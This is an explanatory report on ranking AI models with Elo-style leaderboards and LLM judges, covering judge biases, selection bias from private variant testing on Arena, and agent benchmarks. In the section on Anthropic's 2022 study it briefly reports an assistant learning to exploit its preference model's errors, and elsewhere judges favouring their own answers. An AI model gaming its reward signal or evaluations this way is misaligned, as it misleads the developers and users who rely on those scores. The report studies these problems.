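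The competitors ranged from GPT-4o, which usually came first, to small models such as Llama-2 7B that had no special training in Indian languages and came last, so many pairs were easy to judge. But with only 20 prompts per language, a second group of annotators would probably also have produced a somewhat different ranking, so part of the gap between 0.76 and 1 is not due to errors by GPT-4. The version of GPT-4 in the study is also long out of date, and a current model may be better at judging answers about Karnataka's politics.

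GPT-4 declared fewer ties than people did. When annotators had found invented facts in both answers, GPT-4 chose a winner in 87% of battles, compared with 53% for people. Watts and colleagues checked some examples by hand and concluded that GPT-4 was more easily misled than people by false statements made with confidence. If so, its choices between two bad answers favour models that write confidently, and collecting more battles won't correct this bias.

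### Emotional support

People judging a reply to someone in distress rarely have a correct answer to compare it with. *HEART* (2026), from the company Hippocratic AI and three universities, took 300 conversations between a person seeking help and a supporter, and collected several possible next replies from people and language models. Human raters chose the better of two replies without a list of criteria, while the judging models, from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, received a detailed rubric.

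In 1,125 comparisons, the models agreed with people 78.7% of the time, and people agreed with each other 79.5% of the time. On ambiguous pairs, where the five human raters had no clear consensus, agreement between models and people fell to 61.3%.

When the models disagreed with people, they tended to favour warm replies that could have fitted almost any conversation, such as telling the person that their situation sounds tough. Over many battles, this preference raises the rating of any system that writes such replies. *HEART* found a difference of this kind. Its model judges rated the best AI systems near or above the human writers, but its human judges rated them below the human level on the most demanding conversations.

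Hippocratic AI also entered its own model, Polaris 4.0, which came second with a rating of 1604, behind GPT-5's 1612. A company that competes in its own ranking has a reason to choose criteria that suit its product, so this result needs independent confirmation.

### Research proposals

Judging models did much worse at choosing between research ideas. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety research. Four experienced researchers scored the proposals for each question from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals whose scores from strongly confident researchers differed by at least two points.

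Baig and colleagues estimated how well people would do by drawing a score for each proposal from researchers in the other discussion pair and checking which proposal scored higher. This matched the benchmark's result 77% of the time, and 83% of the time on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the verdicts, or about 55 of the 92. Coin tosses would match 46 on average, and 55 or more about 4% of the time. Since Baig and colleagues tested many models, the best score may be partly luck. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, among the strongest models at carrying out tasks, scored near chance. With 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so it is hard to tell which model judges best.

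Researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before discussion and filtering, but the benchmark leaves out most of the cases that people found hard. The models therefore failed on pairs that people could mostly tell apart. They may have used the wrong criterion, since Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, for two proposals on the same question, models gave too much weight to how directly each one answered it. On 74 pairs of proposals that answered different questions, Fable 5 reached 69%. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models in *TASTE* had enough time and resources to form a considered opinion. Both models and researchers might do better if they could search the literature.

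### Position and output format

In Jha's test, swapping the order of the two answers changed the winner on 44.6% of items with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as the judge, 24.5% with Qwen3.6-27B and 23.7% with Gemma-4-26B-A4B. The rates for the two Qwen models differed by almost a factor of two, so evaluators have to measure the effect for the particular judge they use.

Other studies found much smaller effects. Watts and colleagues repeated 10% of their battles with the answers swapped, and GPT-4's verdict stayed the same more than 90% of the time. Soumik's *Judging the Judges* tested five models and found a position bias of at most 0.04, where zero means no bias. The tasks differed, and closely matched answers make reversals more likely. The measures may differ too. For example, a judge that picks whichever answer comes first on 12% of items, and whichever comes second on another 12%, reverses 24% of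 its verdicts when the answers are swapped but has no overall bias towards either position.

The format of the verdict can matter as much as the order of the answers. Jha asked one judge for its verdict either as JSON, a structured data format, or as a bare label, changing nothing else. The two verdicts matched on only 47.2% of 500 items. The winner changed from A to B on 146 items, and from B to A on only three. When Jha supplied the surrounding JSON text in advance and took the judge's most likely next word as the verdict, 94.6% of the verdicts matched those the judge had written in JSON. The JSON text therefore seems to have caused the change, even though it contains no information about the answers.

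Both effects favour a position or a label rather than a particular system. If every system appears equally often as A and as B, the advantage largely cancels out and the ratings keep their order. But a judge that reverses 45% of its verdicts leaves only 55% of battles with a usable result, so the ranking needs more battles, as it does with random errors.

### Length and style

Length bias doesn't cancel out across battles, because a system that writes long answers does so in nearly all of them. Soumik found that three of the five judges, a Llama model and two Gemini models, favoured longer answers, with a bias between 0.24 and 0.44. Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured shorter ones (−0.12), and GPT-4o was almost neutral (−0.04). A wordy system would therefore rank higher with Gemini as the judge than with Claude. When one answer was cut off, all five judges, including Claude, picked the complete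 one at least 88% of the time.

Formatting had a larger effect in the same study. Formatting bias ranged from 0.10 to 0.76 across the judges, which mostly preferred answers with headings, lists and bold text to plain prose. EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026) reports a similar finding from researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University. Rewriting answers as comprehensive lists reversed GPT-4o's choice in 39.4% of cases, and changing their length reversed it in 36.6%. The length result can be consistent with Soumik's near-zero length bias for GPT-4o, because reversals towards longer and shorter answers may cancel out.

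People like long answers too. In the study of Indian languages, the longer answer won about 60% of GPT-4's verdicts when the difference was between 40 and 100 words, and people favoured longer answers slightly more than GPT-4 did. A judge meant to predict Arena's raw votes should therefore have the same length bias as the voters. If the target is a style-controlled ranking, the judge's verdicts and the votes both need adjusting for length.

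*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) summarises Google guidance warning that judging models can miss incorrect or unsafe answers. A ranking from such a judge can therefore reward a system whose answers are well written but dangerous.

### Preference for one's own answers

In September 2026, Arena reported that judging models choose their own answers 70% more often than people choose them. With an increase of that size, a model that wins 40 of 100 battles when people judge would win 68 when it judges itself, moving from 70 Elo points behind its opponents to 131 ahead. The increase can't be the same for every model, since one that already wins more than 59% of battles would end up winning more than 100%.

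Watts and colleagues found that GPT-4 ranked itself an average of 1.4 places higher than people did, the largest rise among 11 models. The bias can extend beyond the judge's own answers. GPT-4 also ranked Gemma 7B higher than people did, and Google warns in its guidance of higher scores for related models.

A strong model may choose its own answers because they are better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, found that this explains much of strong models' self-preference, but that the preference leads them to misjudge answers to questions they get wrong. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, suggest that in those cases a model that gives a wrong answer to a maths problem may be unable to recognise the right one, whoever wrote it. They compared how often a judge chose its own wrong answers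 with how often it chose other models' wrong answers. Only 51% of the earlier examples of self-preference remained statistically significant.

The distinction matters less for a ranking than it might seem, because a judge that doesn't favour its own answers can still rank its own model too high. If the judge can't recognise mistakes on the questions it gets wrong, competitors that answer those questions correctly get no credit for it. Other models that make the same mistakes as the judge also rank too high.

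Comparing every model with one fixed baseline can limit how much a judge's self-preference distorts the ranking. When the judge and the baseline are the same model, as in AlpacaEval's second version, self-preference lowers every challenger's win rate. If it lowers them all about equally, the challengers' order stays the same. When all models are compared with each other, self-preference moves the judge's own model up the ranking past its competitors.

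### Panels and combined remedies

Swapping the order of the answers removes most of the position bias but doesn't reduce length bias or self-preference. To address self-preference, *HEART* did not let judges assess answers from their own model family. In a comparison between a GPT model and a Claude model, this leaves at most one of its three families of judges, so different judges assess different pairs. The rule also needs a broad definition of "family", because a small model trained on a larger one's answers may share its style.

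A panel's majority vote can correct one judge's errors, but not errors that most of the judges share. If three judges each matched people in 78.7% of comparisons and erred independently, any two would agree about 66% of the time, and the majority would match people 88% of the time. In *HEART*, two judges agreed 85.9% of the time on average, so many of their errors must have been the same. All three agreed in 78.8% of comparisons, so a majority vote would overrule each judge in about 7% of comparisons on average. It could therefore match people at most 7 percentage points more often than the average judge does.

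Soumik compared nine remedies, some of which combined several techniques. Agreement rose most clearly for Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, by 7.3 to 11.5 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o improved by too little to rule out chance. With a combined method, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 71.0% at about a tenth of a cent per battle, against 69.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 at 1.5 cents. Soumik concludes that a cheap judge with the right correction can outperform a leading one. However, on 400 items, the size of the largest set Soumik took from an existing benchmark, 1.5 points is only six verdicts, so the results show that Gemini 2.5 Flash is cheaper but do not establish that it is more accurate.

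Some judges can now test an answer as well as read it. In November 2026, Arena described a method in which agents operate an application before judging it, and reported that this improved evaluation. An agent that uses the application can discover, for example, that a button does nothing, so a polished layout is less likely to mislead it.

### Calibration on human votes

Calibration uses a small set of human votes to correct a large set of model verdicts. Suppose a model judges 10,000 battles between A and B and picks A in 62% of them. People also vote on 400 of these battles, chosen at random. In those 400, the model picks A 61% of the time and people pick A 52% of the time. The model favours A by about 9 points, so the corrected estimate is 62 − 9 = 53%. This corrects for the average effect of length bias, self-preference and any other bias, even one whose cause is unknown.

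The corrected figure still depends mainly on the 400 human votes. If the judge agrees with people 80% of the time, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points, compared with 5 for the human votes alone. Another 100,000 model verdicts would hardly narrow it. For two closely matched systems, and with the best weighting of the two sources, the share of human votes that the judge can save is about

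(2a − 1)²

where a is its vote-level agreement with people.

| Agreement with people | Human votes saved |
|---|---|
| 60% | 4% |
| 70% | 16% |
| 80% | 36% |
| 90% | 64% |

A judge with the agreement rate that *HEART* found would save about a third of the human votes, while one that matched the best model on research proposals would save almost none. The formula assumes that the judge errs about equally in both directions and that the human votes are a random sample of the battles. Human votes on older models may not reveal the judge's bias towards a new one.

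The correction also moves the ranking towards the preferences of the people who cast the human votes. Jha's three judges agreed with crowdworkers more often than with experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points on the comparisons where a judge gave the same verdict in both orders. Jha first suspected that noise in the verdicts caused this gap, but withdrew the explanation because the judges with the fewest reversals had the smallest gaps, not the largest. The judges may have learned crowdworkers' preferences from training data that crowdworkers had labelled, but Jha could not test this. An evaluator who wants a ranking by expert preferences should therefore calibrate on experts' votes, even though these cost more.

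## Testing many variants and keeping the best

A developer who rates many variants of a system and keeps the highest-scoring one will usually get a slightly worse system than its score suggests. Each score is the variant's true strength plus some luck, and the top variant has probably had good luck. The error is small if every variant has thousands of votes, but it still favours developers who test more variants.

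### Why the highest score is too high

Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good variants. Each score has a standard error of 8 points, which takes about 1,900 decisive battles per variant. The scores follow a bell curve around the same true value, and the highest of the 27 is on average 2.0 standard errors above it. The top-scoring variant therefore appears about 16 points better than it is.

| Equally good variants | Average excess of the best score, in standard errors | In points |
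|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 9.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 12.3 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 16.0 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 18.0 |

Most of the bias comes from the first few variants. Going from one variant to ten adds 12 points to the bias, while going from 27 to 50 adds only two.

The usual confidence interval does not account for this, because its formula assumes that the model was not chosen for its score. A 95% interval misses the true score 5% of the time for a variant picked in advance, but about half the time for the highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants. In nearly all of those misses, the interval is too high.

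More votes shrink the bias, since four times as many votes halve the standard error. Testing the winner again takes fewer votes, and it removes the bias if the evaluator scores the model on the new votes alone, because the luck that put it first does not carry over to them. If the evaluator instead pools another 1,900 decisive battles with the old ones, half of the bias, 8 points, remains.

### Luck and real improvement

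Variants usually do differ, and then choosing the one with the highest score also brings a real gain. Let τ be the standard deviation of the variants' true strengths and σ the standard error of each score. If both follow bell curves, the measured scores have a standard deviation of √(τ² + σ²), and the best of 27 looks about twice that much better than the average variant. The real part of this lead is

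τ² / (τ² + σ²)

and the rest is luck. With a standard error of 8 points, the lead divides as follows.

| Spread of true strengths (τ) | Apparent lead of the best variant | Real gain | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| 6 points | 20 | 7 | 13 |
| 15 points | 34 | 26.5 | 7.5 |

When the variants differ a lot, luck matters less because true strength mostly decides which one comes first.

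The real gain from keeping the best variant is an improvement only in what the battles measure. If the variants differ mainly in how cheerful they sound, choosing among them by public vote selects the tone voters like best, which doesn't help a company that uses the model to check contracts.

Readers can also misjudge the developers even when the gain is real. Suppose company A's variants average 1200 points and company B's average 1210, with a true spread of 15 points in both. A tests 27 variants and releases the best, whose true strength is about 1226. B picks one without testing and gets 1210 on average. The ranking is right for someone choosing between the two released models, but it would be wrong to conclude that A generally builds better models.

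### Ratings inside development

Developers have used Elo ratings to choose among their own variants since before Arena existed. In Anthropic's 2022 study, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, crowdworkers chatted with two models at once and picked the better reply at each turn. The researchers converted these choices into Elo ratings and also trained a preference model, which scores answers so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer people will choose. These scores convert directly to the Elo scale, so the researchers could compare the preference model's predictions with the crowdworkers' ratings.

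The preference model matched crowdworkers' choices less often when both answers already had high scores. This is a serious weakness late in training, when a developer needs to tell good answers apart. It also affected what the assistant learned, because training rewarded answers that the preference model scored highly. To measure the effect, the researchers split their human comparisons in half, trained a preference model on each half, and trained the assistant against only one of them. The two models' scores for the assistant rose together at first, but later the score from the model used in training rose above the other. The assistant had learned to write answers that exploited that model's errors, much as picking the top variant exploits errors in its score. New verdicts from the same preference model would not have removed this bias, since the model would have repeated its errors.

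Google's AI co-scientist, a group of agents based on Gemini models, ranks research ideas instead of models. According to *Towards an AI co-scientist* (2025), some agents propose hypotheses for a scientist's research goal and others review them. Each hypothesis enters an Elo tournament at 1200 points. A language model judges the matches, using a simulated debate of several turns for the leading hypotheses and a shorter comparison for the rest. The system then revises and combines the best hypotheses and enters the results in the tournament.

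The system's ratings were tested on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Higher-rated answers were more often correct, and choosing the top-rated answer to each question gave an accuracy of 78.4%. But GPQA questions have known answers, unlike new hypotheses, and a judge that recognises a correct answer may still be unable to tell which of two untested ideas is more promising. In *TASTE*, the best model matched researchers' verdicts on pairs of research proposals only 60% of the time.

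Biomedical experts also compared the co-scientist's output with that of other AI models, but for only 11 research goals. This comparison tests whether the final output is good, but not whether the tournament ranked the hypotheses correctly. To test the tournament, experts would have to judge high- and low-rated hypotheses from the same run without seeing the ratings.

The authors also report that the best ratings rose as the system computed for longer. Some rise would be likely even if the hypotheses never improved, because the highest of 200 noisy ratings tends to exceed the highest of 20. The authors acknowledge that the ratings come from the system's own judge and not from an independent standard. Laboratory experiments supported a few of the hypotheses. Those results are much better evidence for those ideas than a high rating, but they provide little evidence about how the others should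 be ranked.

*AutoSG* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a similar tournament to choose among programs that search for good designs when each trial takes a long time. Testing one such program on antenna design, for instance, can take 75 hours of simulation. AutoSG generates several versions of a program, and a language model compares them in pairs by reading the code without running it. The K-factor starts at 192 and falls as a version goes through more comparisons, so early results move the ratings quickly.

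In nine test runs, Gu and colleagues compared the winner with the versions' true order, which they estimated by running each program five times. They conclude that the tournament reliably finds a top version with 64% of the battles a full round robin would need. Nine runs are too few to establish how often the tournament fails. But they measured the chosen programs' performance separately on standard test problems, so lucky verdicts in the tournament could not inflate those results.

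### Private tests on Arena

The same bias affects competition between companies on public leaderboards. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) audited Arena using records of 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025.

Staff at Cohere led the study, with co-authors from universities and the Allen Institute for AI. They disclose that Cohere's own models compete on Arena. In November 2024 they had asked Arena why one of these models appeared in fewer battles than commercial rivals, and learned that some providers were privately testing several variants. Cohere would benefit from rules that favour its larger rivals less, which is a reason to check the study's interpretations carefully, though many of its counts come from public records that others can check.

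The private variants were harder to count because Arena removes their battles from the data it publishes. The researchers collected about 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had made them. If a model's answers consistently named one company, they attributed the model to that company. They found 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google on the main chat site. They found another 16 from Meta on the image-understanding site, which brought Meta's total to 43. The startup Reka had one, and academic laboratories had none.

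Models sometimes misidentify their makers, so individual attributions may be wrong. The period also came just before Meta released its Llama 4 models, when the company was probably testing more than usual. Singh and colleagues suspect the practice was older. In November 2024, an experimental Gemini model took first place on the 14th, a new version of ChatGPT-4o took it on the 20th, and another Gemini model took it back on the 21st. Google may have been testing several models at once, since it could hardly have developed a new one in a week.

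The companies did not have to publish the scores of variants they decided not to release. The researchers never saw those scores, so they could not measure how much Meta or Google had gained. They estimated the possible gain with a simulation and with tests of Cohere's own models.

In the simulation, the variants' scores averaged 1200. In a summary, the paper reports a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, but in the main text it reports a gain of about 50 points from testing 20. The best of 20 draws lies, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so even the smaller gain requires measured scores with a standard deviation of about 27 points. If each score has a standard error of 8, only 4 or 5 of the 50 points are luck, and the rest comes from assuming that the variants differ greatly in strength.

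### The submission experiments

In March 2025, the team submitted Aya-Vision-8B twice under different names without telling Arena that the two were identical. It also submitted two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, each slightly better than the other on some benchmarks.

| Submission | Lower score | Higher score | Models ranked between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-Vision-8B, two identical copies | 1052 | 1069 | 4 |
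| Aya-Vision-32B, two versions | 1059 | 1097 | 9 |

The margins of error for the identical copies were about 20 points each way. With margins that wide, two identical models will differ by 17 points or more in roughly a quarter of such tests, so the result is ordinary sampling error. Even so, the developer could have published the higher score and moved four places up the table by luck, without improving anything.

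The two larger models differed by 38 points, slightly more than the margin of error of about 34 points on that difference, so the gap is probably partly real. If it is, choosing the version with 1097 points would have given Cohere a model that voters liked better, though by less than 38 points. The experiments show that submitting several variants can help, but they included only one pair of each kind, too few to estimate the typical gain.

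### Who gets the data

Private testing also gives developers data. Companies that run their models on their own servers see every prompt sent to those models. A developer whose model runs on someone else's servers could request only 20% of the data from its battles. When Cohere tested three variants instead of one, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

Singh and colleagues estimated each provider's share of the data from how often its models appeared in battles.

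| Provider or group | Share of the data |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20.4% |
| Google | 19.2% |
| 83 open-weight models together | 29.7% |
| 41 fully open-source models together | 8.9% |

Commercial models with non-public weights received 61.4% in total, partly because Arena showed some models much more often than others. A single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles on its busiest day, compared with 3.3% for Reka's most frequent model.

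Past prompts help a developer prepare for future ones because users repeat themselves. Of the prompts that Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To see how much Arena data could help, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model separately on three mixtures of data, using the same number of training steps each time. They tested the resulting models on Arena-Hard, where GPT-4o judged each answer against one from Llama 3.1 8B, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

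| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The model's win rate against Llama rose 112% in relative terms, taking it from about 205 rating points behind Llama to level with it. Its MMLU scores did not improve, which Singh and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting to Arena's prompts.

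The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that data from Arena is valuable to a company that wants to do well on prompts like Arena's. Companies had very unequal access to that data. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam and doesn't measure how well a model writes a letter or explains code, so a model could become much more useful in conversation while its score stayed the same. The study also didn't test an equal amount of real chat data from another source, which might have helped just as much. Since GPT-4o judged the answers, part of the gain may reflect a style that GPT-4o tends to rate highly.

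### Models that stopped appearing

Singh and colleagues report that by April 2025, 205 of the 243 public models had, without an announcement, almost stopped appearing in battles, while Arena's public code listed only 47 as retired. This affected 80% of proprietary models, 87.8% of open-weight models and 89% of open-source ones. The difference between the groups is modest and may reflect older open models being weaker or less popular. Whatever the reason, a developer could not easily tell that a model's score was no longer being updated.

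An old score can become misleading when the tasks change. Russian prompts rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that was good at Russian but was removed from the site in 2023 would have had little chance to benefit from the increase. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, removing one model before the mix of tasks changed altered the final ranking. Even the order of the remaining models changed, because their old results against the missing model still counted.

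Removals can also break the chains of battles that connect old models with new ones. If no model in one group has ever met a model in another, a Bradley–Terry fit cannot determine which group is stronger. In a second simulation, with seven models and 2,000 battles, restricting which pairs could meet put four models in the wrong place. Singh and colleagues showed that heavy removals could split Arena's battles into separate groups, but not that this had happened.

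### Arena's reply

Arena disputed most of these findings in a written reply. Its main objection was that the size of the simulated gain from private testing depended on a spread of scores that the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Arena estimated that the best of 50 tested variants would score about 11 points too high after 3,000 votes each, and that this bias would disappear as new votes came in.

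The 11-point estimate is plausible. If 35% of the votes are ties and each counts as half a win, 3,000 votes against similar opponents give a standard error of about 5.1 points. The best of 50 equal variants would then look 11.5 points too good. Arena adds in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that the simulation did not separate luck from real differences between variants, and that helping a company find its best model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

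This addresses the claim about luck but not the objection about fairness. A company that can test 50 variants also makes a real gain by choosing among them, which may be much larger than 11 points. If its rivals don't know they can do the same, the leaderboard partly measures how many variants each company tested.

Arena replied that any provider could submit as many variants as the site had capacity for, and that larger companies submit more because they develop more. It said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, including image models, which was two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues had counted four from Cohere on the main site and said these were for their own experiments. Arena's figures weaken the charge that it had excluded Cohere, but they don't show that smaller developers knew about the option. Singh and colleagues also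 found no private tests by academic laboratories.

The two sides also disagreed about whether this policy was secret. Arena pointed to rules published on 1 March 2024, which limited the public leaderboard to models that outsiders could use (LMSYS, 2024). But Arena also promised that a future version of the rules would explicitly allow providers to test multiple variants, which suggests that the existing rules did not make this clear.

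Arena said that the confidence intervals for the identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B overlapped and that the difference in their scores was normal statistical noise. This is correct, but a developer could benefit from that noise by submitting the same model twice and keeping the higher score. Arena also objected that the training experiment measured its 112% gain on Arena-Hard, which uses a fixed set of 500 prompts and a language model as judge, so the result does not imply the same gain in human votes. This objection is fair, although Arena-Hard's makers had promoted the benchmark for its close correlation with Arena's human ranking.

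Arena also rejected a figure of 8.8% for open models' share of battles because the figure left out models such as Llama and Gemma. Arena put the share at 40.9%, which is close to the 38.6% obtained by adding the study's figures for open-weight and open-source models. Arena confirmed that it showed the best models more often to improve visitors' experience, and said that its policy had disclosed this.

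In its first public response, Arena said that its policy stopped providers from reporting their highest score, since it published only the score of the model they released. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, was disappointed by this response and objected that a company could test dozens of models, release the one with the highest score and keep the other scores hidden. This encourages companies to tune models for the leaderboard.

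### Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025, weeks before the study appeared, it advertised an Arena score of 1417, which put the model in second place. The announcement attributed the score to an "experimental chat version", which was different from the version developers could download.

On 8 April, Arena released more than 2,000 battles with the experimental version so that people could judge the answers. In a statement quoted by Willison, Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised for voters, and that Meta had not interpreted the rules as Arena expected. Arena then added the downloadable version to the site. TechCrunch reported a few days later that it ranked 32nd.

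Luck from testing many variants adds perhaps 10 to 20 points, which is unlikely to explain a fall of 30 places. The customisation explains it much better. The experimental version really was good at winning votes, so more votes would have confirmed its high score. Requiring fresh votes therefore can't prevent this problem. The leaderboard also has to make sure it ranks the model that users get.

### What Arena changed

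Arena first changed how it labels scores from private tests. Under LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy*, a model tested alongside more than 10 variants had a "provisional" score until it received 2,000 fresh votes after release. If the best of 50 variants had 3,000 votes and a score 11 points too high, and Arena pooled those votes with the 2,000 fresh ones, the score would still be 6 to 7 points too high when Arena removed the label.

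On 18 September 2025, Arena introduced a "preliminary" tag for every model tested anonymously before its release, regardless of how many variants were tested. The tag stays until the model has "enough" fresh votes, but the policy does not specify how many.

The current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, adopt only part of what Singh and colleagues recommended.

| Recommendation | Arena's current policy |
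|---|---|
| Publish the scores of all tested variants | Arena gives the results for unreleased models privately to the provider |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Providers may test multiple variants if the system has capacity |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | No such quota |
| Choose pairs to reduce uncertainty fastest | Usually equal chances for public models, with adjustments |
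| List all retired models | A public list exists |

A provider may also withdraw an unreleased model before its score has stabilised, so it can stop testing a weak variant early and test another in its place. The policy requires at least 1,000 votes for a score, though Arena says it typically collects more. The earlier version gave 3,000 as the usual target. At 1,000 votes, with the same share of ties as before, the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 18 points too high.

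The rules are stricter about the problem that Maverick exposed, in which the version on the leaderboard differs from the one released. A company that wants a score before a model's public release must confirm in writing that the two versions are identical, release the model within two weeks, and keep it available for at least 30 days. Arena removes the model if the released version differs. An Arena policy from April 2026 still let providers choose a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) for public models under test, but the current text no longer contains that sentence. A system prompt can change the tone and length of a model's responses without changing its weights, so it is another way to create a variant for the leaderboard.

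Arena does not publish all private scores or limit the number of variants, so readers still cannot correct a score for the selection of the best variant. To do that, they would need to know how many variants the company tested and how much those variants differed. In April 2025, Arena reported totals of more than 400 public models and more than 300 pre-release tests, but not how many tests each company had run.

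### Who pays for the leaderboard

Arena earns its money from companies that include the developers it ranks. On 16 September 2025, LMArena began selling AI developers and other businesses a service called AI Evaluations, which includes detailed analyses based on feedback from LMArena's users, samples of that feedback, and guaranteed delivery times. The service is meant to help customers improve their models, so a developer can pay to learn what Arena's voters like and then compete for their votes on the public leaderboard.

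Arena's annualised revenue reached $30 million by December 2025 and $100 million by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). Customers pay for what they use, so the revenue may not recur as subscription revenue would. In October 2026, Arena raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

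LMArena promised to keep the leaderboard free and to rank all public models by the same method regardless of commercial interests. It also promised flexible pricing for open-weight models and nonprofit organisations. Outsiders can check some of this using the published method and the partial release of votes. Private tests are harder to check because their results go only to the provider.

Arena has a conflict of interest, like credit-rating agencies that earn fees from the companies whose bonds they rate. Its customers pay according to use and want to compare variants before release, so a strict limit on private variants would probably reduce what they spend. Publishing every score might lead some of them to test elsewhere. None of the evidence here shows that a payment has changed a public rank.

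## Ranking agents that carry out tasks

A single battle between two agents can take an hour and cost more than $40. According to Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), a leaderboard dated 22 November, Claude Fable 5.2 at its "Max" setting took a median of one hour and cost a median of $33.11 per coding task, while Claude Opus 5.5 took 26 minutes and cost $8.60. If two agents this expensive were 10 Elo points apart, establishing the lead would take about 4,600 direct battles and cost about $190,000.

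Long tasks also amplify small differences in skill. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a single mistake causes failure. An agent that gets each step right 97% of the time finishes 54% of such tasks, while one that gets 98% right finishes 67%. Real agents can often recover from a mistake, which reduces the effect. The wider gap makes the better agent easier to identify, but either agent may succeed on one run and fail on the next, so a single run is poor evidence of how well an agent handles a task. Each repeat costs as much as the first run.

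Voters also find agents' results harder to inspect. Most people can compare two short letters in a minute or two, but Arena found that in one week of 2026, agents on its site wrote roughly 1,000 lines of code per coding session, more than most users would check. An agent may also win because of its model or because of its harness, the software around the model.

### Separate scores for models and harnesses

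Angelopoulos and colleagues extended the Bradley–Terry model to competitors made of several parts. An agent's strength is the sum of its parts' scores:

strength = θ_model + θ_harness + θ_tools

The usual logistic curve then predicts the winner from the difference between two agents' strengths, and fitting it estimates all the parts' scores at once. An earlier research project, also called Agent Arena, used this method to rank models, tools and frameworks together.

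Suppose model A is 60 Elo points stronger than model B, and harness X is 40 points stronger than harness Y. A in Y should then lead B in X by 20 points and win 53% of their battles, even if nobody has tested that pairing. With 69 models and 10 harnesses, the method also requires an evaluator to estimate only 79 scores instead of 690.

The battles must include different combinations of the parts, though. If A always runs in X and B always runs in Y, the difference between the models could account for all of a 100-point lead for A in X over B in Y, or for none of it.

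The sum also assumes that a harness helps every model equally. In the next example, model A works best in harness X and model B works best in harness Y. The last column shows what an additive fit would give after many battles spread equally over all six pairs of agents.

| Agent | Real strength | Additive fit |
|---|---|---|
| A in X | 1200 | 1123 |
| B in Y | 1150 | 1077 |
| B in X | 1050 | 1123 |
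| A in Y | 1000 | 1077 |

The fit gives both models the same score and puts X 46 points above Y. A developer who trusted it would run B in X, where B is 100 points weaker than in Y. Adding a separate term for every combination would fix the error, but the evaluator would again have to estimate one number per agent.

*How good is your harness?* separates the effect of the model from the effect of the harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Choosing the best harness improved results as much as choosing the best model, and some harnesses worked better with some models than with others.

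The position paper *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* goes further and argues that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the model. It limits this claim to models of comparable frontier capability, which makes the claim easier to satisfy, because when the models are nearly equal, most of the variation has to come from something else.

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 tasks. Changing the harness moved a model's pass rate by at most 8 percentage points, or four tasks, but changed the tokens used per solved task by up to a factor of 40. Fifty tasks are too few to rule out a larger effect on success. A voter who sees only the finished work could rate two agents equal even if one costs many times more to run.

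### Battles on identical desktops

*Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) applies Arena's method to agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. A user picks Windows or Ubuntu, sets up the desktop (for instance, by uploading a file) and types a task. Two anonymous agents then attempt it at the same time on identical cloud computers. The user watches recordings of both, chooses the better agent or a tie, and marks whether each one completed the task correctly. The site then reveals the agents' names.

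The researchers collected 3,418 votes from the public and from paid participants. They removed duplicate and unsuitable tasks, as well as agents that did very badly in their first 100 votes. This left 2,201 votes from 1,058 people on 12 agents. The table shows seven of these agents.

| Agent | Elo-scale score | Votes | Tasks marked correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1167 | 416 | 52.0% |
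| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1140 | 507 | 52.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 1092 | 533 | 49.9% |
| Operator | 1064 | 511 | 37.4% |
| CoAct-1 | 1043 | 110 | 41.8% |
| GPT-5 | 1002 | 108 | 34.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 829 | 377 | 11.8% |

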